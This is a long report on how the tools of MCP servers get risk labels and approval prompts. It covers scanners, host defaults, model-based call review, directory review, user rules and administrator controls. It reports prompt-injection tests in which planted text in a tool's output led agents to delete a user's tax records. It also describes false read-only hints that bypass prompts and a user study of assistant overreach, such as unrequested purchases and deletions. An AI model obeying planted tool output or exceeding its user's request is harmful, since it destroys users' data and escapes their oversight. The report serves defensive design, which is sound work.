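Most security scanners look for attacks and vulnerabilities instead of capabilities, so their findings can't be used directly as risk labels. A correctly written `delete_note` tool, for example, has no vulnerability but still needs a warning. Conversely, *VIPER-MCP* found that an older scanner, MCPSafetyScanner, often reported ordinary access to files or programs as evidence of compromise. Such findings are false alarms in a vulnerability report, but they could still correctly describe what the tool can do.

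Scanners also miss many of the malicious servers they are built to detect. In *When MCP Servers Attack*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) generated 120 malicious servers and tested two scanners on them. mcp-scan, which concentrates on tool descriptions, caught 4. AI-Infra-Guard, which has a language model read the code and configuration, caught more than half but was weak against attacks that consisted of misleading text. mcp-scan has to start a server to examine it, so any malicious start-up code runs before the scan finishes. A labeller should therefore run mcp-scan only in a sandbox.

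Scanners that check only the tool list still performed badly in 2026. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested version 4.8.1 of Cisco's mcp-scanner on recorded agent sessions, some of which involved a tampered server. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the sessions with an attack and 16.3% of those without one, so its warnings did not help identify attacks. It missed attacks that changed only the code and those that reworded the malicious instructions. A second product, which monitored the running system, flagged every session, including the harmless ones.

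Software that compares code with descriptions has made more progress. DCIChecker found 192 of the 197 mismatches that people confirmed, while Agent Scan, an MCP scanner, found 50 and Semgrep, a general code scanner, found 5. The comparison favours DCIChecker because Shi, Zhang and colleagues drew the sample from DCIChecker's results and the other two tools were built for different purposes.

In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) assembled 64,611 servers for the largest test of scanners. Existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers risky. Fewer than half of the alerts in a manually checked sample were correct, and the scanners often contradicted one another. Schipper (2026), in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, describes a scanner that puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. A host that prompted for every tool on a flagged server would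 prompt for nearly all servers with the first set of results, but for only a minority with the second.

Using a language model does not by itself prevent false alarms. For Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an agent based on Google's Gemini searched the code of about 19,000 servers and reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second pass by the same model removed obvious errors and left just over 15,000. The researchers then gave 2,287 of these to an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which upheld 438, or 19%. Haiku is a small model and may have rejected some real vulnerabilities, but a labeller using only Gemini would have obtained very different results from one using only Haiku.

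Scanners also give conflicting results for agent skills. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can load. In *After the Party* (2026), at least one of three scanners flagged 24,148 of the 61,990 skills that all three had covered, but all three flagged only 446. An estimated 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged deserved a flag.

Some of this disagreement arises because scanners look for different things. According to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), VirusTotal, which checks files for malware, flagged 72.8% of the skills that the registry judged malicious. Another scanner, SkillSpector, flagged 6.8% of those skills, but 75.3% of the ones judged suspicious but not malicious. Combining scanners therefore covers more kinds of danger but also produces more false alarms. Before using any scanner, a labeller should test it on tools whose behaviour is already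 known, including enough harmless ones to measure how often it raises a false alarm.

### Servers that a labeller cannot inspect

None of these methods works fully on a remote server with private code. Afsar counted all 24,135 servers in the official registry in August 2026 and found that 49.7% were available only remotely, up from 42.6% in July. Some operators publish their source code, but outsiders normally cannot confirm that the server runs the published version.

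A labeller can still call a remote tool and examine the reply. The reply would show that `list_notes` returns notes, but not whether the operator also keeps a copy or passes them to someone else. Testing `delete_note` means deleting something on a live service, so the labeller needs a test account with nothing valuable in it. The labeller may also have difficulty finding the server again. *Exposed by Design* (2026) ran its full set of tests on 414 of 640 confirmed remote servers, and reports that 41.6% of servers changed or disappeared within three days.

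Without code, the labeller has to rely on descriptions. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) used descriptions to predict how easily an attacker could plant instructions in the content a tool reads. Evaluators then checked the predictions against source code where it was available. On 97 of these tools, their ratings agreed with the predicted risk labels 69.8% of the time on average, and seeing the code lowered the agreement. A host should treat labels based on descriptions with caution.

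Local servers have the opposite problem, since their code is often available but many do not run. Of the 400 packages in Afsar's random sample, 150 failed to start properly, 53 needed credentials and 2 were no longer available. *MCP-SandboxScan* managed to test 35 of 91 repositories. Chen and colleagues used AI agents to repair faulty ones, after which about 37,000 of their 64,611 servers (58%) supported dynamic analysis.

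A server that fails when a labeller tests it may also fail for users, in which case it hardly needs a label. Servers that require credentials do need labels, because they work for paying customers and often hold data worth protecting. A labeller can read their code without an account but needs one to test them.

### What inspection costs

Only one of these studies gives times per tool. The others give figures for whole servers, which the table converts to per-tool figures by assuming nine tools per server, the average in *Parasites in the Toolchain*.

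| Method | Per server | Per tool |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in mcp-sec-audit | Under 2 seconds | Under 1 second |
| Permission list written by models (AgentBound) | About $0.17 | About $0.02 |
| Permission list written by a person (AgentBound) | 20 minutes | About 2 minutes |
| Model reading the code (AI-Infra-Guard) | About $0.50 and 10 minutes | About $0.06 and 1 minute |
| Automated description check and test run (*Parasites in the Toolchain*) | 675 seconds | 75 seconds |
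| Human review of that check and run | 568 seconds | 63 seconds |

The methods produce different things, so the cheapest may not be the best value. A permission list covers a whole server. The time for mcp-sec-audit comes from one small example. The dollar prices are for models from 2024 and 2025, and Yao and colleagues do not give the cost of their more careful procedure.

Human review is likely to be the largest expense. At $60 an hour, 63 seconds of review costs about a dollar, many times what the models cost per tool. A labeller with a limited budget can issue the models' warnings without review and have reviewers check the tools that the models label safe to run unattended.

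## Labels set by the host application

The host determines whether a tool call runs, waits for the user or fails, whatever labels exist. A host in effect treats every tool as safe if it has no approval step, or as dangerous if it prompts before every call. Host makers can take over labelling from server authors in five main ways, and many combine them.

| Approach | What happens when the agent calls `delete_note` | Example | Main weakness |
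|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore annotations and always ask | The user gets a prompt, as for `list_notes` | Gemini CLI, Zed | Many needless prompts |
| Classify each call | A second model reviews the call | Claude Code, Qwen Code | The model's mistakes |
| Ship a list | The host asks if the tool is on its maker's list | Cherry Studio | Few tools are on it |
| Let users set rules | The user's own rule applies | Claude | Users put off the decision |
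| Review servers before listing them | The author's annotation applies, after a review | Claude, ChatGPT | Tools can change, and users can add unlisted servers |

The lists that ship with hosts are short. Yao and colleagues found that Cherry Studio prompts the user only for certain tools on its own file server, and LobeHub only for blacklisted shell commands and files that hold credentials. Neither list would trigger a prompt for `delete_note` on a server the user had added. Crush, a coding agent, instead uses a list to exempt five tools from its usual prompt. A host's maker can easily judge the few tools it supplies, but a list covering everyone else's tools would amount to a label database.

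### What hosts do by default

Most open-source hosts take none of these steps by default. Yao and colleagues examined 41 of them: 25 applications, such as coding assistants and chat programs, and 16 software development kits (SDKs) for building agents. An AI coding agent traced how each host's code handles an ordinary MCP call after a fresh installation. A second agent from a different company repeated this for 20 of the hosts and reached the same result each time.

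Of the 41 hosts, 32 have no approval step. These are all 16 SDKs and 16 of the 25 applications. Of the other nine applications, seven prompt before ordinary calls, one decides based on annotations, and one uses a model as a classifier. A destructive annotation had no effect in 39 of the 41 hosts.

Users and developers can change these defaults. Seven of the SDKs have an approval option that is off by default, and five others let a developer insert a check before each call. The remaining four offer neither. An SDK's maker can reasonably leave approval to the application developer, but the developer then has to know that nobody else is handling it.

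*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) reports similar results from a much larger sample. A language model classified the code of 1,723 applications on GitHub, and 37.2% contained a step that holds a tool call until the user approves it. Far more (77.2%) had settings that enable or disable whole servers or tools, but an enabled tool then runs without further approval. The 37.2% may include approval steps that are off by default. In the chat application 5ire, for example, Majeed and colleagues found a dialog for allowing a tool once, always or never, while Yao and colleagues recorded no approval step in its default setup.

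Yao and colleagues also tested seven hosts on a server with a `delete_note` tool. When the tool had a destructive annotation and no other safeguard, four SDKs and the coding agent opencode deleted a note on request without asking for approval. Crush and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, showed an approval dialog first.

The user wanted the deletion in that test. In a second test, the output of `list_notes` contained a planted instruction to also delete the user's tax records. Across five inexpensive models and the same four SDKs, agents carried out the planted deletion in 479 of 1,200 runs. One model never attempted it, and the rates for the other four varied widely. On the server whose only safeguard was the annotation, all 180 attempts succeeded, and none of the four SDKs acted on the tool's label even though it was correct.

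If a host doesn't ask the user to confirm a destructive tool call, the server usually doesn't either. An estimated 90% of destructive tools in the official registry have no confirmation step of their own, and some server authors expect hosts to provide one. For example, a server for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves".

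### What stricter defaults would achieve

When Yao and colleagues paired 269 destructive tools with the 25 applications, 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced approval step. Including the SDKs raised the share to 74.9%.

Closed-source applications seem to do better. Adding seven of them, including Claude Code, Claude Desktop and Cursor, lowers the two figures to 47.5% and 64.0%. The size of the drop implies that practically no destructive tool would run unapproved in any of the seven. However, Yao and colleagues judged these applications from their documentation, and they did not count an approval as missing when a classifier made the decision. The percentages weight every host equally, regardless of how many people use it, so they don't measure the share of real tool calls that run unapproved.

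The study then estimated the effects of three changes. The figures below are for the 25 open-source applications. The last column covers harmless tools that the study's software had flagged as possibly destructive.

| Change | Destructive tools that run unapproved | Destructive tools that the server refuses to run | Harmless flagged tools for which the user has to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
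| Every host passes on servers' questions to the user | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless the author marks the tool read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses to run until a person approves | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Passing on servers' questions achieves little because few servers send any. Making servers refuse unapproved calls would stop all such calls, but it would also make most destructive tools unusable, since most hosts cannot pass the questions on. The third change is the only one a host maker can make alone, and it follows MCP's defaults.

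The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools whose authors declare them read-only or non-destructive. The study's software missed most destructive tools, and including those raises the figure to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts. Reading the defaults more strictly can't catch these tools, but an independent label could. It could also clear the harmless tools behind the 82.6%, which their authors had either left unannotated or marked destructive. That percentage comes from only 97 tools, all of which the software had flagged as suspicious, so it doesn't show how many prompts an ordinary session would contain.

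A rough calculation suggests that catching dangerous tools is easier than clearing harmless ones. Yan's classifier missed 14% of forbidden tools and wrongly stopped 4% of others. At those rates, if a host ran a tool unattended only when both the author's annotation and the classifier called it safe, and their errors were independent, about 0.8% of destructive tools would run without approval, compared with 5.4% using the annotation alone. The share of harmless tools needing approval would rise from 82.6% to about 83%. If the host used the classifier alone, that share would fall to about 4%, but 14% of destructive tools would run unattended.

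Results in practice would probably be worse, because an author who overlooks a side effect when choosing the annotation will likely omit it from the description too. Even so, adding the classifier's warnings to MCP's defaults carries little risk for a host maker.

### Hosts that act on the author's annotations

Codex is the only host in the survey that relies mainly on annotations to decide when to ask for approval. According to Yao and colleagues, it skips the prompt if a tool is annotated as non-destructive and as either read-only or closed-world. Marking `send_email` non-destructive is therefore not enough to skip the prompt, because the tool reaches outsiders and so isn't closed-world. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* specifies that a tool with a destructive annotation always needs approval, even if it also has a read-only one.

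*The Writes Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an optional, stricter setting, added in July 2026, that lets only read-only tools run without a prompt. Users also can't approve a tool for the rest of the session, so they have to approve each call to any other tool separately. With this setting, `archive_project` would cause a prompt even though its vendor labels it non-destructive. Vaughan reports that the ordinary "auto" setting runs tools without annotations, which conflicts with the survey's account of the code. The survey is probably the better guide because it is more recent and cites a specific version.

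Codex can also send approval requests to a reviewing model instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The model reviews an MCP call only if the tool's annotations or the user's settings already require approval. If a false read-only annotation lets `delete_note` run without a prompt, the model doesn't review the call either.

VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, prompts before most MCP calls, but not for tools marked read-only or servers running in a sandbox. The host controls the sandbox, but the server author sets the read-only label, so VS Code would need an independent label to check it.

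### A model that reviews each call

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, relies less on fixed labels. In current versions, interactive sessions start in "auto mode", in which a second model reviews actions before they run. Anthropic gives the order of decisions, which is roughly as follows:

1. The user's own rules to allow, ask about or deny particular actions apply first.
2. Read-only actions and most file edits in the working folder then run without review.
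3. The classifier reviews nearly everything else.
4. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and continues with the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

This method labels the call instead of the tool, so it can treat two uses of `execute_sql` differently. The classifier reads the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls, so it can compare an action with the user's request. It does not read the results of tool calls, so instructions planted in a web page or a note cannot reach it directly.

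Because the classifier doesn't receive tool results, it may be unable to determine whether a call to a tool such as `delete_note` would delete a shopping list or a tax record. The call contains only the note's identifier, and the title is in the output of `list_notes`. A developer can supply such missing information with a hook, a script that runs after a tool call and can add a comment for the classifier.

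Server authors can still ask for stricter treatment by marking a tool `requiresUserInteraction`, which prompts the user even if one of the user's own rules allows the tool. The second step is riskier for someone who connects servers by unknown authors, and is worth testing. If an author's `readOnlyHint` is enough to make a call count as read-only, a false hint would bypass the classifier.

Anthropic warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace review of sensitive operations. Yan cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some actions that went beyond the user's request when the wording was deliberately ambiguous. Qwen Code's developers adapted it from Gemini CLI and, in a change similar to Claude Code's, replaced Gemini CLI's prompt before each call with a classifier.

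When no user is present, both Claude Code and Codex refuse by default. If a developer runs Claude Code from a script without choosing a mode, it denies any call that needs approval unless the developer has allowed it in advance. In the test with `delete_note`, Codex refused every call when it ran without a user. The 16 SDKs in the survey, which developers often use for unattended agents, would let such calls through.

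### Reviewing servers before listing them

Anthropic and OpenAI each run a directory of servers for their assistants, and both require annotations. Server authors still write the labels, but either company can refuse to list a server whose labels are missing or wrong. The table is based mainly on Anthropic's review criteria and OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
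|---|---|---|
| Hints the author must set | `readOnlyHint` or `destructiveHint`, whichever applies | `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint` |
| What counts as destructive | Modifying or deleting data | Anything irreversible, including sending a message |
| What the author supplies | A test account with realistic data | A demo account, test cases and a written justification of the hints |
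| Check before listing | An automatic scan | Automated scans or manual reviews |
| Check after listing | For some servers, a test of every tool | Repeated scans of the tool definitions |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's definitions of "destructive" conflict. Renaming a project is destructive under Anthropic's wording because it modifies data, but not under OpenAI's because the user can undo it. An author who wants a server listed in both directories with one set of annotations has to choose which definition to follow, and the choice affects every other host that connects to the server.

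Both companies also have rules that make annotations more useful. Anthropic rejects any tool that combines reading and writing, so the author of `manage_files` would have to split it into separate tools, each with its own label. OpenAI counts a tool as destructive if it can do irreversible harm in any of its modes or through a side effect. It does not accept a tool as read-only if the tool changes anything, even a log. Under that rule, `list_notes` could not be marked read-only if it also updated a "last opened" date.

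It is less clear how thoroughly reviewers check whether annotations are true. OpenAI lists annotations that don't match a tool's behaviour as a common reason for rejection, and a developer quotes a rejection on this ground in the forum post *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*. In the same message, OpenAI asked the developer to confirm that every hint was set to true or false, so a "mismatch" may sometimes only mean an empty field. Another developer reports in *MCP submission blocked* that the submission form itself checks for empty fields.

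Anthropic's documented checks focus more on whether annotations are present than on whether they are accurate. Anthropic's *What is MCP?* attributes 30% of rejections to missing annotations. Reviewers test every tool only on servers that receive the "Verified" label, and Anthropic describes this as a test of quality and compatibility, not a security audit. A test that `list_notes` returns notes could easily miss a second, undeclared effect.

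Other listed servers get the "Community" label after an automatic scan. Anthropic states that tools run the same way under either label and that read-only tools can run without confirmation. An unknown author can therefore apparently remove the confirmation prompt by setting `readOnlyHint`, with no check beyond the automatic scan. A host maker that wanted its review to count as independent labelling could skip the prompt only for tools whose behaviour a reviewer had checked. This would be less convenient, and host makers have their own reasons to want fewer prompts.

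Anthropic warns that a server's author can change its tools after the review. OpenAI regularly fetches the tool definitions, and if an author has changed one, ChatGPT keeps using the old definition until the new one passes automated checks. But OpenAI stores only the definitions, and calls go to the author's live server, so these checks cannot detect a change made only to the server's code.

Reviews also cover only the listed address. Users can add any other server to Claude by entering its address, without a review. Anthropic describes how a vendor can list a version with cautious defaults and give corporate customers a separate address with wider permissions. A company that uses the separate address can't assume that the review covers it.

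### Rules written by users

A host can instead leave the labels to its users. In *Claude*, a developer's guide to setting up read-only access, Hartherz explains that users can allow or block single tools or whole groups, usually one for read-only tools and one for tools that write or delete. The groups presumably follow the server author's annotations, so blocking the second group would not stop a destructive tool that its author had marked read-only. Hartherz also warns that auto mode treats "Needs approval" as permission. According to MCP Blog (2026), an unsigned site, ChatGPT's developer mode gives each tool a "READ" or "WRITE" badge based on `readOnlyHint`, and tools without the hint get "WRITE".

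People can set rules about consequences, such as "never delete anything", without understanding each tool. Yan tested such rules in August 2026 with 113 participants who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven were *overreach*, meaning that they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions, buying a $25 lounge pass and permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

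The first group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model allowed eight of the actions and referred the other ten to the participant. The third group began by setting a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of the four everyday consequences.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
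| Overreach actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts that participants approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The 20-point gap between standing rules and approving every action remained after statistical adjustment. The 14.5-point gap between standing rules and the group with the reviewing model was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Standing rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time, counting the time spent choosing rules.

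Of the 140 rules, 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The other 81% were "ask", which left the decision to a prompt, and participants approved two thirds of the overreach when asked.

Some of this caution about firm rules was sensible, because the "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the tasks required. But every action involving private information was overreach, so a "never" rule there would not have blocked anything the tasks required. Even so, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for private information. They could not have known in advance what the assistant would try to read.

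The experiment doesn't show why people with standing rules approved more. They saw prompts only for the consequences they had set to "ask", so some comparisons left out the least permissive participants. That can't explain the whole gap, because 60% of all overreach actions went ahead in this group, compared with 40% in the group that had to approve everything. Yan recruited some participants for the standing-rules group alone, but the result was similar without them. People who have already set a rule may feel that the system has vetted whatever reaches them, but nobody tested this.

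Approving overreach was not always a mistake either. In the group that decided every action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Other approvals are harder to defend. Before the simulation, participants said how they would want the assistant to handle some of the same actions. In the standing-rules group, participants approved 24 of the 56 prompts for overreach they had said the assistant should never do. The simulated actions had no real consequences, so people may be more careful with their own money and messages.

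A host maker is unlikely to get the missing labels from users. For most consequences, participants chose the answer that produces another prompt. Asking them whether they felt in control would not have revealed this problem, because all three groups reported a similarly high sense of control.

Yao and colleagues estimate that stricter defaults would cut unapproved calls from 60.7% to 5.4%. They count a destructive tool as covered if the user gets a prompt, whatever the user then answers. In the results above, 12 of 34 people in the group that blocked the most overreach approved the permanent deletion of the timesheet, so stricter defaults would prevent fewer unwanted deletions than the estimate suggests.

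A host's response to a warning may matter as much as who issues it. The model in the second group referred all seven overreach actions to participants, who approved nearly half. Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked any action that its classifier judged out of bounds, and the user would have had to override the block. However, blocking stops useful work when a warning is wrong, and Yan's model also referred three actions that the tasks required.

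A simple switch may work for users who want a firm limit. In March 2026 the Model Context Protocol maintainers reported that about 17% of users of GitHub's server had turned on its read-only mode. For everyone else, Yan suggests that the host propose narrower rules based on past decisions. If a user keeps approving emails to one colleague, the host could offer to allow those and still require approval for new recipients. The host would still need labels written by somebody else to identify which tools send email.

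## Labels set by an organisation's administrator

An administrator's labels and rules apply to a whole organisation. Setting them up and maintaining them takes six steps: list the servers in use, admit or refuse each one, label the tools on the admitted servers, set a rule for each label, enforce the rules, and review changes.

### Listing the servers

*Going Deeper* (Trent, 2026) describes an organisation where one Microsoft console listed 122 MCP connections and another listed 5 MCP servers. Both figures could be right, because the 122 were connectors available to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and the 5 were servers that Defender, Microsoft's security software, had detected and classified. Microsoft turns its own connectors on by default, so employees may never have used most of those available to Copilot.

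An administrator who labelled only the 5 connectors in use would leave out others that any employee could start using tomorrow. Labelling all 122 available connectors could mean weeks of work on ones that nobody uses. Either list could also omit a server that a developer has added to a coding tool on a laptop.

Trent therefore recommends combining several sources, including the Copilot catalogue, Defender's list, the configuration files of AI applications on employees' computers, and network traffic. Traffic logs can reveal remote servers that no catalogue lists, but not local servers, because those exchange messages with the host on the same machine. Each entry should record the server's address or start command, owner, users, tools and authentication method.

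A gap in the inventory typically shows up later, when a server missing from the list appears in a traffic log or configuration file. Trent points out that a short Defender list beside a large catalogue usually means that detection is limited, not that the risk is low.

Old entries also need checking. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the security company Ox Security examined 5,095 server hostnames from three public registries and found that more than 2% no longer led to a server. Some of those names were for sale, and anyone who bought one could impersonate the old server to every host that still had it configured.

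### Admitting or refusing each server

Administrators usually admit servers or tools through an *allowlist*, a list of what is permitted, and everything else is blocked. Before adding a server, the administrator needs to know who operates it, what data it will receive and where that data will go. Ox Security found that nearly 16% of the hostnames it examined led to machines outside the United States, and MCP has no field for a server's location.

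Some products allow everything by default. According to Topedia's *How to disable all Federated Copilot Connectors by default* (2026), Microsoft enables all of Copilot's federated connectors, which reach other services over MCP, for every licensed user unless an administrator turns them off. This includes connectors it adds in future. Microsoft also scheduled an August 2026 retirement for the command that turned them all off, and moved the control to a different setting in October. Anyone who relied on the old command should check that the connectors are still off.

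Microsoft's Power Platform, which companies use to build their own apps and agents, offers an allowlist that blocks every certified connector and action until an administrator adds it, according to a Microsoft notice reposted by the IT firm itelio. The platform checks the list when someone builds an agent and again when the agent runs. Microsoft confirms that administrators can restrict MCP servers this way.

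A strict allowlist can lead employees to install their own local servers, which should appear in the next inventory. Employees are less tempted to do this if they can easily request a server. Anthropic lets Claude users request a connector from its directory, but on Enterprise plans an owner first has to turn requests on.

### Attested admission

An allowlist normally identifies a server by its address or package. A proposal from May 2026 would have the host check a signed statement about the server as well. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, describes the system, which Metere's company, Enclawed, includes in its software for running agents. It works in four steps:

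1. The server publishes a short document with its identity, the most sensitive class of data it may handle, and a digital signature.
2. Before the first tool call, the host fetches the document and checks the signature against a list of trusted keys.
3. The host confirms that the signer may approve servers for that class of data, and that the class is high enough for the task. If the document names particular addresses, the server's address must be among them.
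4. The host permits only the tools on the administrator's allowlist for that server, whatever other tools the server offers.

In the strict version of the software, a server that fails the check cannot connect. The open version gives a warning but lets the host proceed.

Metere reports that the software passed all 48 of its own tests. It also rejected all 27,025 different tool names that a language model produced to get past the allowlist, for example by adding a second command to a permitted name or replacing letters with lookalikes. The model also forged 14,378 clearance documents, and the software rejected them all.

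These large numbers add little evidence, because working code should reject every attempt. The host accepts a tool name only if it exactly matches one on the list, and the model had no key to sign its forgeries. A smaller set of hand-designed tests was more informative, because it exposed a flaw in an earlier version that let an attacker present one server's document from another address. No test examined whether a cleared server should have been cleared, or whether the allowlist contained a dangerous tool.

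The example that motivated the system was connecting Enclawed's agent to Google's Gmail server. Google publishes no signed clearance document, so Enclawed's software skips that check and relies on its own signed connector and the allowlist. In a live test, the software allowed a Gmail tool that was on the list and blocked one that was not. Until server operators publish clearance documents, the allowlist is the part of the system that an administrator can use, and other products already offer allowlists.

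Clearance also can't replace a risk label, because it applies to a whole server and concerns the sensitivity of data. The same clearance would therefore cover both `list_notes` and `delete_note`. Metere leaves clearance for individual tools, and expiry dates for individual documents, to future work.

### Labelling the admitted tools

For each tool, the administrator can start from an existing label and add what the organisation knows about how it uses the tool. Deletion may not matter if `delete_note` acts on a test account, but when the tool can delete the company's only copy of its customer notes, even an approval prompt may not be enough protection.

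A tool's label should stay separate from the rule for acting on it. If an administrator relabels `delete_note` as harmless to stop prompts on a test account, another team that connects the same server to real data will inherit a false label. It is safer to leave the label as "destroys" and make an exception for the test account.

An administrator can also adopt the server author's labels without noticing, for instance by setting one rule for all the tools that Claude groups as read-only. That grouping probably follows the author's annotations, so the administrator should first check it for tools whose names or descriptions suggest they can make changes. After deployment, the mistake would show up in the connected service's own log as changes made by a supposedly read-only tool.

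In its course on introducing Claude to a company, Anthropic recommends starting with read-only access for the groups that work in each system. A group gets write access once its work clearly requires it and the person responsible for the data approves. In the course's example, every group can read the company's files and wiki, but only the engineers can write to the ticket tracker. Starting with read-only access also avoids having to withdraw write access later, which breaks any workflow that employees have built on it.

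### Setting a rule for each label

The three main office assistants give administrators different amounts of control over connected tools.

| Assistant | What an administrator can set | What happens when a server adds a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", for a tool or a whole connector | It presumably takes the connector's setting, if there is one |
| ChatGPT | Which actions are on, and when ChatGPT asks the user | The administrator chooses whether to enable all new actions, only those that read, or none |
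| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Whether a connector is on, and for which groups | Microsoft is introducing automatic updates, with automated screening |

Copilot leaves much of the decision to users. Xcelcor's *Copilot can now edit and delete data in your other apps* (2026) explains that Copilot asks before each change by default, but users can choose "Always allow" for a tool. Microsoft has also offered some customers a page for blocking MCP servers, though blocking a server also removes its harmless tools.

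Claude's "Needs approval" setting removes the "Always allow" option from the user's menu. A test of Claude Code by Ox Security suggests why an administrator might want this. A malicious server asked to read a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then asked for a type of file that often holds passwords, and got it without another prompt. Anthropic replied that this was the documented behaviour. The test used an old model, Haiku 3.5, but the permission would have covered the second request with any model. Permanent approval is therefore unsuitable for a tool whose risk depends on its arguments.

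On Claude's Enterprise plans, administrators can also give different roles different rules, which can combine in unexpected ways. If an employee has two roles, Claude takes the more permissive of the two roles' rules, compares it with the rule for the whole organisation, and applies whichever is stricter. Suppose the "Staff" role blocks `delete_note`, the "Engineering" role always allows it, and the organisation's rule is "Needs approval". An engineer with both roles can use the tool, with a prompt each time. To block it for everyone, the administrator has to change the organisation's rule.

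Anthropic's *Set up role-based permissions on Enterprise plans* describes how to find such mistakes. The settings page shows a warning when two roles treat a connector differently. An administrator can also have an employee ask Claude to use a blocked tool, and Claude should reply that it has no tool for the task. The employee must have a custom role, because role restrictions don't apply to owners and ordinary administrators.

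OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* specifies that ChatGPT's settings for when to ask for approval apply to conversations. For "workspace agents", which employees build to do particular jobs, the builder decides which actions are available and when the agent asks for approval. An administrator who requires a prompt for `delete_note` in conversations therefore has to check these agents separately. Under the "Allow low-risk actions" setting, ChatGPT rather than the administrator decides which actions count as low-risk. Some apps offer no control over individual actions, so the administrator can only allow or refuse the whole app.

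### Enforcing the rules

A setting in one host has no effect in another. Anthropic enforces its connector rules on its own servers, so they apply to Claude on the web, on phones and in Claude Code, but they do not cover a server that an employee runs locally.

For coding tools, an administrator can install managed settings that employees cannot override. Claude Code runs a connector's tool without a prompt only if both the managed settings and the connector rules allow it. In November, GitHub added a related control that lets companies require MCP servers and other additions to its coding assistant to come through plugins, according to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming*. An organisation can also run a private registry, a catalogue of approved servers for employees to install. These controls limit which servers run, but a permitted server still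 needs rules for its tools.

A gateway can give several hosts the same set of labels. IBM's *Tool Annotations* explains how to do this with ContextForge, an MCP gateway. After the administrator registers a server, ContextForge retrieves its tools. The administrator can then edit each tool's annotations in a web form or through a programming interface. For example, if the notes server's author had marked `delete_note` as read-only, the administrator would change `readOnlyHint` to false and set `destructiveHint` to true.

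A host that connects through the gateway should then receive the administrator's labels in the ordinary annotation fields. Codex, for example, would now ask before running `delete_note`, without any change to Codex or the notes server.

The method works only if the host acts on annotations, but nearly all the open-source hosts that Yao and colleagues examined ignore annotations by default. With those hosts, the gateway has to hide the tool or block the call.

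Relabelling also hides who wrote each label. If the administrator has reviewed 40 of a server's 50 tools, the other 10 may still carry the author's annotations, and the host cannot tell which are which. The administrator should therefore first set every unreviewed tool to the most cautious values. IBM likewise advises marking a tool destructive when in doubt. Its instructions do not cover what happens to edited annotations when the gateway retrieves the server's tools again, so an administrator should edit one label, refresh the server and check that the edit is still there.

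Even a rule that works in the host or gateway may not protect the server itself. In *Copilot Studio*, Gomez (2026) built a demonstration in which separate agents for sales, finance and inventory shared one server with eight tools. Microsoft's platform limited each agent to its own tools, whatever the model tried to do. But the server required no password or key, so anyone who could reach its address could call any of the eight tools.

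The same problem arises if employees can reach a server without going through the gateway. The administrator can test for it by calling a blocked tool directly at the server's address. The server should refuse any caller without credentials, and only the gateway should have those credentials. Giving the agent a read-only account in the connected service protects the data even if every label is wrong.

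### When an approved server adds a tool

An administrator may approve a notes server that offers only `list_notes`, and the server's author may add `delete_note` a month later. If the approval covers the whole server, every agent that uses it can gain the new tool at once.

Microsoft is making such additions faster. Until now, developers have listed a Copilot agent's MCP tools in its package and had to republish the agent to change the list, which could take days or weeks. With "dynamic tool discovery", Copilot fetches the current list from the server while the agent is in use, so a new tool can reach users almost immediately. Microsoft is starting with its own agents and extending the feature to federated connectors, according to a notice reproduced in itelio's *Introducing dynamic tool discovery for MCP-based agents and connectors*.

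Microsoft screens each new or changed tool before activating it, using classifiers that check for planted instructions and breaches of its rules on responsible AI. A `delete_note` tool with an accurate description would presumably pass, because it is neither malicious nor offensive. Administrators can see on an agent's details page that its tools may change, but they can't turn off dynamic discovery separately. An administrator who objects has to disable the whole agent or limit who can use it.

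An administrator's earlier approval of a connector can come to cover actions the connector could not originally take. Copilot's own connectors could at first only read data from other services. *Copilot Cowork Governance* (Heil, 2026) reports that Microsoft began in early October 2026 to introduce tools that create, change and delete data, and announced their general release on 9 November. An administrator who had approved a connector in the summer because it was read-only could no longer rely on that reason. KBY Technologies' *Copilot Federated Connectors Write and Delete Data* advises administrators to open each connector and check what it may now do.

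The remedy is to block new tools until someone approves them. ChatGPT does this for servers that a company connects itself. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT saves a "frozen" copy of the tools and their inputs when an administrator first approves the server. When the administrator later refreshes the list, new tools are off by default and ChatGPT shows the changes to existing ones.

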